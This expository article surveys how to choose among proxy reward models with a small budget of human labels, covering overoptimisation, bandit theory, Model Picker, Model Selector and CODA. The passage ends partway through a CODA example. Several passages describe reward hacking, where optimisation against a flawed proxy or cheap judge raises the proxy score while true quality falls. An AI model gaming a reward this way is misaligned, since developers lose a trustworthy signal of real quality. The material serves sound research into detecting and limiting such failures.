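# Choosing which proxy reward model to trust with few human judgments

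## The choice between candidate reward models

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another AI system's outputs roughly as people would. Developers use reward models mostly to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. Many of the qualities they want in an answer, such as helpfulness or tact, have no formula or answer key, and people cannot grade every answer that a training run produces. The reward model's score therefore serves as a proxy for human judgment. Every proxy makes some errors, and a developer often has several proxies that make different ones. Careful human judgments could distinguish between them, but the developer can collect only a few. Several methods try to learn as much as possible from those few judgments. A proxy whose errors are rare but serious is difficult for these methods to detect.

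### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The modern practice of fitting a reward to human choices goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which a person compared short clips of an agent's behaviour. With language models, people usually compare two answers to the same prompt, and each careful choice is one human label.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. The developer takes a language model and adds a small final layer that outputs a single number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1950s statistics, then turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2:

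P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, with a penalty of −log P for each choice. The penalty is 0.13 when the model scores the chosen response two points higher than the other and 2.13 when it scores it two points lower, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. A developer can therefore compare the choices that two reward models imply, but not their raw scores.

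In reinforcement learning, the language model (here called the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats over many rounds. Best-of-n is a simpler method in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy.

### Where the candidates come from

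*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) sorts reward models by the source of their preferences (people or other AI models) and by the form of the score. Some output only a number. Others, known as LLM judges, are language models that write a verdict in words. An LLM judge may use a rubric, a written list of criteria for a prompt, and score an answer by the share of criteria it meets. A developer can also compute an implicit score from the probabilities that a trained language model assigns to an answer. Each form allows many candidates, because changing the base model, the batch of comparisons or even the random seed produces a model with different errors.

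The choice of reward model can matter a good deal. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took nine popular, high-performing reward models and used each to train a separate copy of one language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. The best copy was rated 1216 and the worst 1172, while the original model was rated 1178. The size of the reward model was a poor guide to the result. One with 7 billion parameters produced a copy rated 1204, a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family produced one rated 1173, and the largest of the nine, with 340 billion, produced the copy rated 1172.

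Human labels are the expensive part of choosing between reward models. Lambert says each one costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. A smaller contract with a labelling firm comes to around 500,000 dollars. Judgments that need a physician or a security engineer presumably cost more, and fewer people can give them. AI labels are cheaper but can't simply replace human ones, because as a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human data as noisy but not very biased and AI data as biased but not very noisy. Bias is the worse defect for choosing between proxies, because noise averages out as labels accumulate. A judge that shares one candidate's bias toward long answers will keep favouring that candidate however many labels the developer buys.

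### Overoptimisation

A proxy can look accurate and still do damage once a developer optimises against it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt. Two are common, at 49% each, with true quality 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has quality 0.4, but it triggers a spurious feature in the proxy, which ranks it first. The proxy ranks the two common answers correctly, so when two randomly drawn answers differ, it picks the better one about 92% of the time.

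Under best-of-n, average quality in this example first rises and then falls. It is 0.74 with a single answer and 0.84 at n = 4, because the good common answer nearly always appears and the bad rare one seldom does. At n = 16 it falls to 0.76. At n = 100 it is only 0.47, because the rare answer appears in 87% of batches and the proxy chooses it whenever it appears.

That rise and fall is called overoptimisation, which means training or selecting against a proxy past the point where gold reward peaks. Gold reward is the standard that an experiment treats as true, whether it comes from human labels, an automatic checker or a stronger model. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives the general reason, which is that good prediction on the reward model's training outputs does not guarantee good prediction on the different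 outputs that optimisation favours.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people, and smaller proxies learned from its choices. Under best-of-n the gain in gold reward followed a simple curve:

gain = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from those of the original policy. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and for best-of-n that divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance.

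The formula implies that the best proxy depends on how hard the developer plans to optimize against it. Suppose one proxy has α = 1 and β = 0.2, and another has α = 0.8 and β = 0.1. The first yields more gold reward up to roughly n = 150, and the second yields more beyond that.

Newer methods have not removed the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the open language model Qwen3-8B on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a cheap judge to score answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model on a separate medical test. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. Both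 judges are language models, so their scores are not human judgments. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in one judge could not make its score fall while the other's rose, though they grant that the two curves alone cannot rule out that the stronger judge's errors shift as the trained model changes.

Not every flawed proxy behaves this way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant, which ranks every output correctly even though all its scores are wrong. Gao and colleagues show that certain kinds of independent random noise make optimisation less effective but never make gold reward fall. Errors are dangerous when they occur on outputs that optimisation favours, and a few of these can outweigh good average accuracy.

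### The decision and its four goals

Suppose a developer has K fixed proxies, a pool of N unlabelled comparisons, each a prompt with two answers, and a budget of B human labels, with B far smaller than N. Running every proxy over the whole pool costs little compared with human labelling, so the developer knows each proxy's choice on every comparison before collecting any labels. In active model selection, the method picks a comparison, obtains a person's choice, updates its estimates and repeats until the budget is spent, then selects a proxy. If V is the true worth of a proxy, the regret of the decision is the V of the best candidate minus the V of the selected one.

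The choice between proxies depends on how V is defined. The simplest definition is accuracy over the pool. A developer worried about rare disasters may instead weight each comparison by the harm a wrong choice would do, and one who plans to train on the proxy wants V to be the gold reward of the resulting policy. These definitions can rank two proxies in opposite orders. In the three-answer example, a rival proxy that puts the two common answers in the wrong order but ranks the rare one last would be right on only 8% of differing pairs. Yet best-of-100 under this rival gives quality 0.60, compared with 0.47 under the proxy that is right on 92%.

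Which comparisons a developer should label depends on what the labels are for. Picking the best candidate requires labels only on comparisons where the candidates disagree. When two candidates agree, they are both right or both wrong, so a label doesn't change the gap in accuracy between them. Ranking all K candidates is harder, because the method must also separate lower-ranked candidates, such as the fourth and fifth. The extra effort is worthwhile if the developer wants to carry several candidates forward to a more expensive test.

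Rejecting unfit candidates means comparing each one with a fixed standard instead of with the other candidates, because even the best of them may be unfit. In the trial by Frick and colleagues, training with four of the nine reward models produced a copy rated no better than the original model, so a developer choosing among only those four would have done as well to skip the training. Agreement between candidates doesn't show that they are fit, since they may all share an error. Estimating one proxy's error means measuring the error of a single candidate, perhaps one already in use, and giving a margin of uncertainty. For this, the labeled examples must represent the whole pool, or the method must correct for how it chose them.

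The proxies stay fixed under all four goals. In active reward learning, the better-known problem, labels are bought to train a reward model. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compared eight rules for choosing which pairs to label, retraining the model after every batch. The strongest rules chose pairs where the two answers differ widely in the model's internal representation but the model is unsure which is better. More recently, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tests the trained models by best-of-8 on 1,000 fresh prompts, with two other reward models as judges instead of people.

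A comparison that every candidate gets wrong is a good training example, but it doesn't help to choose between the candidates. There is also a case for holding some labels back from training. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and found that the best attainable gold reward rises in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40%. A few hundred extra labels would therefore barely improve a proxy already trained on 300,000, but using them to compare candidates might show that another one is better.

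### Three ways to spend a label

The formal problem above assumes that each label records which of two outputs a person judged better. This is the cheapest kind of query, and one label can test all K candidates at once, because we already know which output each candidate scores higher. Frick and colleagues assembled 16,038 such labels from votes on Chatbot Arena. However, if no one has yet optimised a policy against the proxy, the pool of pairs may lack the answers that would expose its worst errors.

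A person can instead judge the behaviour of a policy trained on the proxy. This shows the effect of optimisation directly, but the developer must first train a policy for each candidate. Frick and colleagues call this route "prohibitively expensive" as a routine check. Their own trial took nine training runs and 12,190 human votes, and they stopped at nine reward models because of the cost. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also distinguishes evaluating the reward model from evaluating the policy, and notes that a good policy often does not require a perfectly accurate reward model. Judging a reward model on pairs can therefore underrate it as well as overrate it.

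People can also judge the reward function itself if it is readable, as a rubric is. Many rubric criteria are templates that recur across prompts, such as "well-organized", so one judgment on a criterion bears on every prompt that uses it. A reviewer might well foresee that a tidy bulleted summary would satisfy that criterion whatever the content, which is the kind of shortcut Yang and colleagues warn of. A reward model that outputs only a number can't be reviewed this way. Reading a rubric won't reveal every problem, however. Late in the medical training run, the weaker judge gave credit on about 40% of criteria where the stronger judge gave none. Much of that error may come from how the weaker judge applied the criteria, which a reviewer reading only the rubric would not see.

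## How many judgments theory says are needed

The number of human labels a developer needs depends partly on how many proxies each label can test. A person's choice between two answers tests all K proxies at once, whereas a judgment of a trained policy tests only the proxy used to train it.

Learning theory treats labelling pairs and testing trained policies as separate problems. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, illustrates the difference with an investor and a news website. The investor buys one stock but sees the day's prices for all the others, which is full feedback. The website shows a visitor one headline and gets no data on whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. This is bandit feedback, named after the gambler who chooses between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and sees only what the chosen machine pays. Labelling pairs gives full feedback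 and resembles learning from expert advice, in which a forecaster follows one of several experts each day and then sees how all of them did. Testing trained policies is a bandit problem in which each policy is an "arm".

Under bandit feedback, the number of judgments needed grows in proportion to the number of candidates. *An Optimal Elimination Algorithm for Learning a Best Arm* (Hassidim, 2020) gives a method that finds a candidate within ε of the best, with error probability δ, using about (n/2ε²) × ln(1/δ) judgments when the number of candidates n is large. For 20 policies, a tolerance of three percentage points and a 5% chance of error, this is roughly 33,000 judgments. Under full feedback, the same judgments can be used to evaluate every candidate. The number needed then grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, because extra candidates only add more chances for one of them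 to look good by luck.

### Two proxies three points apart

Suppose proxy A picks the answer that people prefer on 72% of the pairs in a pool, proxy B does so on 69%, and they pick different answers on 10%. On each disputed pair exactly one of them is right, and the whole three-point gap comes from these pairs. If A is right on a share p of those, then

0.10 × (p − (1 − p)) = 0.03

which gives p = 0.65.

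The developer now labels n disputed pairs, drawn at random, and keeps the proxy that is right more often. This goes wrong only if A wins no more than half of them, 15 points below its true rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent samples strays from its true value, limits the chance of that:

P(wrong choice) ≤ e^(−2n × 0.15²) = e^(−0.045n)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln 20 / 0.045 ≈ 66.6, which rounds up to 67 labels.

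If the developer instead draws pairs from the whole pool, only one in ten is disputed, so collecting 67 useful labels takes about 670 in total. The other 600 or so don't help the developer choose between A and B.

The same steps work for any two proxies. If they disagree on a share s of pairs and their accuracies differ by g, the bound asks for 2s² ln(1/δ)/g² labels on disputed pairs, or 2s ln(1/δ)/g² on random ones. At 95% confidence:

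| Gap in accuracy | Disputed pairs | Better proxy right on those | Labels, disputed pairs only | Labels, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 10% | 65% | 67 | 670 |
| 1 point | 10% | 55% | 600 | 6,000 |
| 3 points | 30% | 55% | 600 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 2% | 75% | 24 | 1,200 |

As the last row shows, a few judgments can be enough to separate two proxies only one point apart if they seldom disagree, because the better one then wins most of the disputes. A developer can compute the share of disputed pairs before collecting any labels, but can't know the gap until the labels arrive.

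Hoeffding's inequality overestimates how many labels are needed. An exact binomial calculation shows that about 30 disputed labels give a 95% chance of picking A when its true win rate is 65%. If careless labelling randomly flips one label in five, A wins only 59% of the labelled disputes, and the Hoeffding bound rises from 67 to 185.

### If one candidate is perfect

Far fewer labels suffice when one of the candidates is never wrong and the labels contain no mistakes, because a single error then rules out a proxy. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) studies the natural strategy for this case, which is to repeatedly label the item that splits the remaining candidates most evenly and discard every candidate that got it wrong. If every split is even, each label halves the number of candidates, so K candidates take about log₂ K labels (4 for 16 candidates, 10 for 1,024),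 and no method can guarantee finding the correct candidate with fewer.

There may be no pair that splits the proxies evenly. Suppose 16 proxies agree on every pair, except that 15 of them each differ from the rest on one pair of their own. A label on any of those pairs usually removes only one proxy, so the search can take 15 labels. Nowak gives conditions that rule this out. Roughly, some weighting of the pairs must balance each proxy's answers between the two options, and it must be possible to move between any two pairs in small steps, with few proxies changing their answer at each step. Under the most favourable version of these conditions, 16 proxies need at most 7 labels.

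Nowak also allows for wrong answers. The simple remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. Another remedy needs fewer questions, a number proportional to log K. After each answer, it raises the weight of candidates that agree and lowers the weight of those that disagree, but discards none. Both remedies assume that repeated answers are independent, so asking the same person again would not count as a separate answer. They also assume that one candidate is right on every question once the noise is removed.

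Reward models don't meet that last condition. In the example above, a developer who dropped a proxy after its first mistake on a disputed pair would discard the better proxy 35% of the time.

### When every candidate makes mistakes

In the realistic case, the number of labels needed grows as one over the squared gap, so halving the gap quadruples it if the share of disputed pairs stays the same. With several rivals, the closest ones require most of the labels. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity for Best Arm Identification* (2015) analyses the bandit version and shows that the number of samples needed is, up to logarithmic factors, the sum of one over the squared gap for each inferior arm. If four rivals trail the best by 3, 6, 12 and 24 points, the closest accounts for three quarters of that sum. In the same analysis, if any arm within ε of the best is acceptable, gaps smaller than ε count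 as ε, which limits the number of labels that near-ties require.

Having more candidates can also reduce the advantage of labelling only disputed pairs. Suppose the developer has 20 proxies, A and 19 rivals that each differ from A as much as B does. Keeping the total chance of error at 5% takes about 132 labels on each rival's disputes with A, up from 67. If all the rivals differ from A on the same pairs, the same 132 labels can be used for every comparison. If they differ from A on different pairs, the disputes can cover the whole pool. Restricting labels to disputed pairs then excludes nothing, so the developer needs about 1,320 random labels and loses the tenfold saving in the first example, which depended on few pairs being disputed.

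The general theory of active learning, where a method chooses which examples to label while learning a classifier, also supports moderate expectations. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) notes that exponential savings usually appear only with fairly simple sets of candidate classifiers and favourable kinds of noise. Hanneke, in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proves that some saving is always available, even when no candidate is perfect. The main term in the optimal label count equals the term for random labelling multiplied by a factor proportional to the best candidate's error rate, so the saving is large when that candidate is nearly perfect and much smaller when, like proxy A, it is wrong on 28% of pairs.

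### Rejecting proxies by elimination

All these formulas use the gap, which the developer doesn't know in advance. Successive elimination doesn't need to know it, because it checks the evidence as it accumulates. *Accelerating Machine Learning Algorithms with Adaptive Sampling* (2023) gives the algorithm for the bandit version, which starts with every arm in play. In each round it samples the surviving arms, computes a confidence interval for each one's average, and drops any arm whose interval lies entirely below another's. It stops when one arm remains, and with probability at least 1 − δ that arm is the best. Poor arms are dropped early. The proof in *Near Optimal Best Arm Identification for Clustered Bandits* (2025) implies that an arm 24 points behind the leader is almost certainly out by round four, and one 3 points behind by round seven. Later rounds need more samples per surviving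 arm, because that number grows as one over the square of the gap that the round can detect.

Jain and Jamieson (2020), in *A New Perspective on Pool-Based Active Classification and False-Discovery Control*, adapt the rule to a fixed set of classifiers evaluated on the same labels, as reward models are here. Their method draws items at random from the whole pool but requests a label only if the remaining candidates disagree on the item. At intervals it compares every pair of remaining candidates and removes any that trails another by more than the confidence bound. Skipping items on which all remaining candidates agree introduces no bias, because those items would add zero to the difference between any two of these candidates.

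Hoeffding's bound gives a rule for rejecting one of two proxies, with a 1% allowance for error at each check. After 100 labels on pairs the proxies disagree about, the developer can reject a proxy if the other has won at least 66. After 400 labels, 231 wins are enough. Because the developer doesn't know the gap between the proxies in advance, they must check more than once and divide the total allowance for error among all the comparisons and checks.

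The set of disputed pairs shrinks as candidates are eliminated. Suppose a third proxy, C, is right on 60% of pairs and disagrees with A on 20%. If A is right on 80% of the pairs where they disagree, the earlier calculation shows that 17 labels on those pairs are enough to separate them. Once C is eliminated, the pairs on which only C differed need no more labels, and the remaining labels go to comparing A and B, which are harder to tell apart.

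This procedure only compares proxies with each other, so the last one left may still not be good enough. Rejecting a proxy for missing a fixed standard takes a much larger sample. To show that a proxy with 69% accuracy misses a 72% requirement, the developer has to estimate its accuracy over the whole pool, which takes about 1,660 random labels by the same inequality. One such sample can test all K proxies if it is made modestly larger to allow for the extra tests.

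### A budget for testing one model at a time

The methods so far keep collecting labels until they reach a set confidence level, but a developer with a fixed budget needs the best choice that the budget allows. Madani, Lizotte and Greiner (2004), in *Active Model Selection*, study this problem for the bandit case, where each test gives information about only one model. They represent each model as a coin with an unknown chance of landing heads, where heads means that the model did well on a random case. The learner starts with a probability distribution over each coin's chance of heads, flips one coin at a time until the budget runs out, and then picks one coin for all future use. Madani and colleagues measure the average regret of that choice, which is how far the chosen coin's chance of heads falls below the best coin's on average.

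A flip is useful only if some result of it would change the final choice, so the best coin to flip next may be one that looks worse. In one of their examples, the learner has one flip left, and the estimated chances of heads are 1/3 for coin 1 and 1/4 for coin 2. Flipping coin 1 can't change the choice, because even tails would only lower its estimate to 1/4, level with coin 2. But if coin 2 comes up heads, its estimate rises to 2/5 and the learner switches to it. Flipping coin 2 therefore raises the expected quality of the final choice from 0.333 to 0.35.

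An optimal plan must specify the next flip after every possible sequence of results. With ten coins and three flips, there are already ten million possible plans. Madani and colleagues prove that finding an optimal plan is NP-hard when flips have different costs, so an efficient algorithm for it would also yield efficient algorithms for a huge class of problems widely believed to have none. They prove this by showing that a solver for the coin problem could also solve the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. They leave open whether the coin problem is still hard when every flip costs the same.

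Because an optimal plan is generally impractical to find, they compare simple policies. One is round-robin, which flips each coin in turn. They derive its exact regret when every chance of heads is equally likely at the start. With ten such coins, the best one averages 91% heads. By their formula, 40 flips shared equally lead to a choice that averages 81%, and 400 flips reduce the regret to about one point. Depending on the problem, however, round-robin's regret can be arbitrarily many times that of the optimal plan. The same is true of choosing flips at random or looking only a fixed few flips ahead.

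Madani and colleagues recommend a policy called biased-robin, which keeps flipping the same coin as long as it lands heads and moves to the next coin after a tail. It ignores both the starting distributions and the remaining budget, yet it came close to the optimum in small simulations and did best overall in larger ones with up to 30 coins and 70 flips. In all of these simulations, every flip used the same amount of the budget and every coin had the same starting distribution. The simulations did not involve trained models or human judges, and Madani and colleagues proved no guarantee for biased-robin.

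If each coin stands for a policy trained on a proxy, the first flip requires a whole training run, and each later flip requires only one more human judgment. The coin model accounts for the effort of each flip but not for the initial training, so a strategy that moves quickly from coin to coin would be less attractive than the simulations suggest.

### Model Picker

*Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers* (Karimi, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) presents Model Picker, a method that works on a stream of items and decides, as each one arrives, whether to request its label. Karimi and colleagues place this problem between expert advice and bandits, because the method sees how every candidate did on an item, but only if it requests the label.

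The method gives each candidate a weight that falls exponentially with its estimated number of errors. For each label an incoming item might have, the method determines which candidates would be wrong and computes the weighted variance of the errors across all candidates. The largest of these variances is the probability of requesting the label. For a pair of answers, this reduces to W(1 − W), where W is the total weight of the candidates that prefer the first answer. An even split gives a 25% chance of requesting the label, a 90–10 split gives 9%, and full agreement gives zero.

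Any item with some disagreement also has a minimum probability, which is √(ln K / 2t) for the t-th item. With ten candidates, this minimum is about 11% at the hundredth item and 3% at the thousandth.

Because the method is more likely to collect labels for highly disputed items, a plain count would overrepresent errors on them. Importance weighting corrects this by counting each error as 1/q errors, where q is the probability that the method would collect that item's label. An error on an item with a 9% chance of being labeled counts as about 11, to account for the ten or so similar items the method skipped. On average, each candidate's estimated error count then matches its true count, excluding items that every candidate gets wrong. The minimum probability limits how much any single label can count.

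Model Picker's main guarantee concerns the mistakes it makes while running. At each item it predicts the label by following one candidate, chosen at random according to the weights. Over T items, its expected mistakes exceed those of the best single candidate by at most

2√(2T ln K)

Karimi and colleagues call this excess regret. It adds up over the whole stream, whereas the regret of a selection concerns only the final choice. For 20 candidates and 10,000 items, the limit is about 490 extra mistakes, or 5 per hundred items. The guarantee holds even if an adversary arranged the stream in advance, and no method could improve on it by more than a constant factor, even by seeing every label. It also implies that a stream of 8 ln K/ε² items is enough to bring the final choice's expected shortfall in accuracy below ε. For 20 candidates and a shortfall of three percentage points, that is about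 26,600 items, only some of which need labels.

The theorems give very loose bounds for proxies A and B. They guarantee at most a 5% chance of choosing the wrong candidate only after about 75,000 disputed pairs. Their upper bound on the number of labels used by then is about 8,900, compared with 67 from the simple calculation. The constants in such bounds reflect the method of proof as much as the difficulty of the task. For comparison, Hassidim's algorithm improved the best earlier bound for its problem by a factor of more than 6,000 in some cases.

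Model Picker performs far better in practice than its theoretical bounds guarantee. It found the best of 102 image classifiers with 90% confidence using labels for 13% of the images. Later methods, such as CODA (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025, *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*), also choose which examples to label based on where the candidates agree and disagree.

### A test with only two queries

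In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) study how a person could check that an agent which has already learned its values will act well by the person's own. They prove that two queries are enough, however many states the world has, whereas learning the agent's reward function from scratch takes a number of queries that grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

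The tester has a reward R(s) for every state s, rescaled so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. The agent perfectly maximises its own reward function, R′, which the tester cannot see. The tester builds an artificial environment where, in each intermediate state, the agent can either stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and to the worst state otherwise. An agent that agrees with the tester on which states are best and worst will stay if R′(s) is above α and gamble if it is below.

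The test uses two such environments. In one, the tester sets α slightly below R(s) in every state, and an aligned agent should always stay. In the other, α is slightly above R(s), and the agent should always gamble. If R(s) is 0.6 and the margin is 0.05, the agent must refuse a 55% gamble and take a 65% gamble, so R′(s) lies between 0.55 and 0.65. Brown and colleagues show that an agent that passes in every intermediate state must also agree with the tester about which states are best and worst.

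The remaining step is to bound how much errors in the reward can worsen the agent's behaviour. The margin is ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. An error of that size at every step adds up to at most ε/2 over the agent's whole future. The agent can therefore overrate its own plan by at most ε/2 and underrate the best plan by at most ε/2, so it loses at most ε by the tester's standard, in any environment with the same states and rewards. An agent that passes is thus aligned to within ε, but an agent whose reward differs harmlessly from the tester's can still fail.

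Each "query" here reveals the agent's entire policy, meaning its choice in every state, so it provides much more information than a human label. For a language model, the states would include every text it might produce.

The theorem also needs three assumptions, and neural reward models strain all of them:

- **A known testing reward.** This fails outright. Setting the gambles requires the correct reward for every state, and a developer who had that would have no need of a proxy. Human labels are a way of finding out a little about R, and the theorem takes all of R as given.
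- **A rational agent.** A policy trained on a reward model maximises its score only approximately, and it may behave differently in an artificial environment from the way it behaved in training. The developer can avoid this problem by examining the reward model directly, since its scores are open to inspection. Brown and colleagues point out that if the tester can read R′, comparing it with R is simple. That comparison still needs R.
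- **Freely built environments.** A tester can't construct a gamble between the best and worst possible texts for every other text. Even rescaling the proxy's scores would require its highest-scoring text, which may be an answer that nobody has seen and that exploits one of its errors.

Brown and colleagues also show that fewer judgments can be enough. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features that the person and the agent share, a handful of comparisons can verify the agent. In a small grid world with a goal, ordinary squares and water, two comparisons between routes are enough to verify any rational agent. A neural reward model also computes its score as a weighted sum in its final layer, but people don't judge answers by the features in that sum.

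They also prove that no finite number of observations can establish exact alignment if the tester can only watch actions sampled from the agent and knows nothing else about it. An agent that chooses at random might happen to choose correctly every time it is watched.

Their experiments also tested agents in a driving simulation where the tester's values had to be learned from preferences. When a computed reward function replaced the person, the best tests classified agents with 100% accuracy, and one of these needed only six questions, selected from 100 preferences already collected. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's preferences was right 72% of the time.

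## Replay experiments on data with known labels

Guarantees like Model Picker's are far looser than actual performance, so researchers mostly compare selection methods by experiment. In the usual design, called a replay, the experimenter runs every candidate on a fully labeled dataset and hides the labels from the method. The method requests one label at a time and, after each one, picks the candidate it ranks first. Since the experimenter knows every label, they can calculate the regret of each choice.

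Cumulative regret adds up the regret after every label, so a method that stays three points short of the best candidate for 100 labels scores 300. Some replays instead report the share of runs in which the method picks the best candidate. A replay needs no new human labels, so experimenters can repeat it hundreds of times. The candidates in replays so far have been classifiers and language models.

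### Rules for choosing the next label

Random sampling is the baseline. It labels items drawn evenly from the pool and names the candidate with the most correct answers.

Committee entropy, also called uncertainty sampling, treats the candidates as a committee and labels the items on which their votes are most evenly spread. It counts a poor candidate's vote as much as a good one's, so it can use labels on items that only poor candidates get wrong. The most disputed items may also be unusual, and a candidate that does well on them may do badly on the rest.

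*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) addresses that second problem when the goal is to measure one model's error. Choosing the items a model is least sure about makes the model look worse than it is, because those items are harder than average. The method therefore draws items at random with unequal but known probabilities and, like Model Picker, corrects for these with importance weights. Ideally, an item's probability would be proportional to the model's loss on it. That loss is unknown until the item is labeled, so a second model, the surrogate, predicts it.

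If the pool has N items, the budget is M labels and the method chose its m-th item with probability q, that item's weight is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

With 1,000 items and 100 labels, the first item drawn has a weight of 1 if its probability of being drawn was the ordinary one in a thousand, 0.32 if the method was four times as likely to draw it, and 3.7 if it was a quarter as likely. The weighted estimate is correct on average, but a single mistake on an item where the surrogate predicted little risk of error can count almost four times. Kay and colleagues note that such estimates vary widely until the developer has collected many labels. They adapted active testing to model selection by using the candidates' combined prediction as the surrogate and summing the sampling probabilities computed for each candidate.

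*Active Model Selection: A Variance Minimization Approach* (Hara, Matsuura and colleagues, 2024) presents VMA, a method designed for model selection. It chooses which examples to label in order to estimate the difference between candidates' losses with little variance.

Model Selector and CODA don't use these weights. Both keep a running probability that each candidate is the best. They choose the item to label with the highest expected information gain, which is the average drop in uncertainty they predict from labeling it. They measure uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one candidate is certain to be the best and one bit when the best is equally likely to be either of two.

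### Model Selector

*All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) presents Model Selector, a method that relies on one number, ε, the assumed chance that the best candidate gets an item wrong. All candidates start with the same probability of being best. After each label, the method multiplies the probability of every candidate that was right by (1 − ε)/ε, then rescales all the probabilities to total 100%. If ε is 0.4, the factor is 1.5, so when five of ten candidates get the first item right, they rise from 10% to 12% each and the others fall to 8%.

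For each unlabelled item, Model Selector tries each possible label, calculates the resulting probabilities and averages their entropy over the labels. It then requests the label of the item with the lowest average. When the budget runs out, it returns the candidate with the most correct answers on the labelled items, so it uses the probabilities only to choose which items to label.

Okanovic and colleagues found that the method often works better when ε is larger than the best candidate's error rate, which makes it react less to each label. If the best candidate is right 90% of the time, its error rate is 0.1. Setting ε to 0.1 gives a factor of 9, so three lucky answers multiply a candidate's odds by 729. They chose ε without human labels by treating the candidates' most common answer as the truth, replaying the procedure on these made-up labels and keeping the value that worked best. On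 a dataset called Drift, where the candidates had learned from data very different from the pool, ε was 0.5, which makes the factor 1 and the method behave like random sampling.

The replay covered 18 collections with more than 1,500 image and text classifiers. For each collection, Okanovic and colleagues drew many random pools and counted the labels each method needed to identify the best classifier every time. Model Selector needed up to 94.15% fewer labels than the strongest competing method, usually committee entropy.

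The savings were smaller when any candidate within 1% of the best accuracy was acceptable. The largest saving was 72.41%, and Model Selector needed more labels than the best competing method on three collections: 24% more on Drift, 12% more on QQP (a test of whether two questions mean the same thing) and 6% more on one version of the ImageNet photo collection. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, the saving fell from 93% with a tolerance of 0.1% to 8% with a tolerance of 1%. The competing method had used most of its extra labels there to separate candidates that were almost equally good.

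### How CODA works

Model Selector treats all of a candidate's mistakes alike. CODA, the method of Kay and colleagues, also records which classes each candidate confuses. If a wildlife classifier takes one fox for a dog, it may well have done so in other photos, so one label can change the method's view of many items. The procedure has five steps:

1. CODA adds up the candidates' predicted probabilities for each item and takes the class with the highest total as a provisional label, called the consensus label.
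2. For each candidate, it builds a confusion matrix, a table of how often the candidate gave each answer for each consensus label. It blends this with a neutral table and treats the result as an uncertain first guess about the candidate's true error rates.
3. From these guesses it calculates a range of plausible accuracies for each candidate, and then the probability that each candidate's accuracy is the highest.
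4. For every unlabelled item, it tries out each possible label and calculates how much the entropy of those probabilities would fall on average. It requests the label with the largest expected fall.
5. When the true label arrives, CODA adds a small amount to the matching entry in each candidate's table and returns to step 3.

As an example of one update, suppose candidates A and B judge the same 20 pairs of answers, and the two classes are "first answer better" and "second answer better". They agree on ten pairs and disagree on ten. A is more confident on every disputed pair, so the consensus label always matches A's choice. Each class has ten consensus labels, including five of the disputed pairs. Within each class, A matches the consensus on all ten pairs and B on five.

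With the default settings, each entry in a candidate's table starts at 2 + 0.2 × (number of pairs). In each class, A starts with 4 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones, while B starts with 3 for each. CODA treats these numbers as past results, so A's expected accuracy is 67% and B's is 50%. Each estimate rests on only six imaginary results, so both are very uncertain, and the probability that A is better is 74%.

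CODA now evaluates a pair where A scores the first answer higher and B scores the second higher. To make the effect easy to see, this example counts the label as one full result and keeps the two classes equally common. If the person prefers the first answer, A's entries for that class become 5 and 2 and B's become 3 and 4, which raises A's probability of being better to 81%. If the person prefers the second answer, the entries for that class become 4 and 3 for both candidates, and A's probability falls to 62%.

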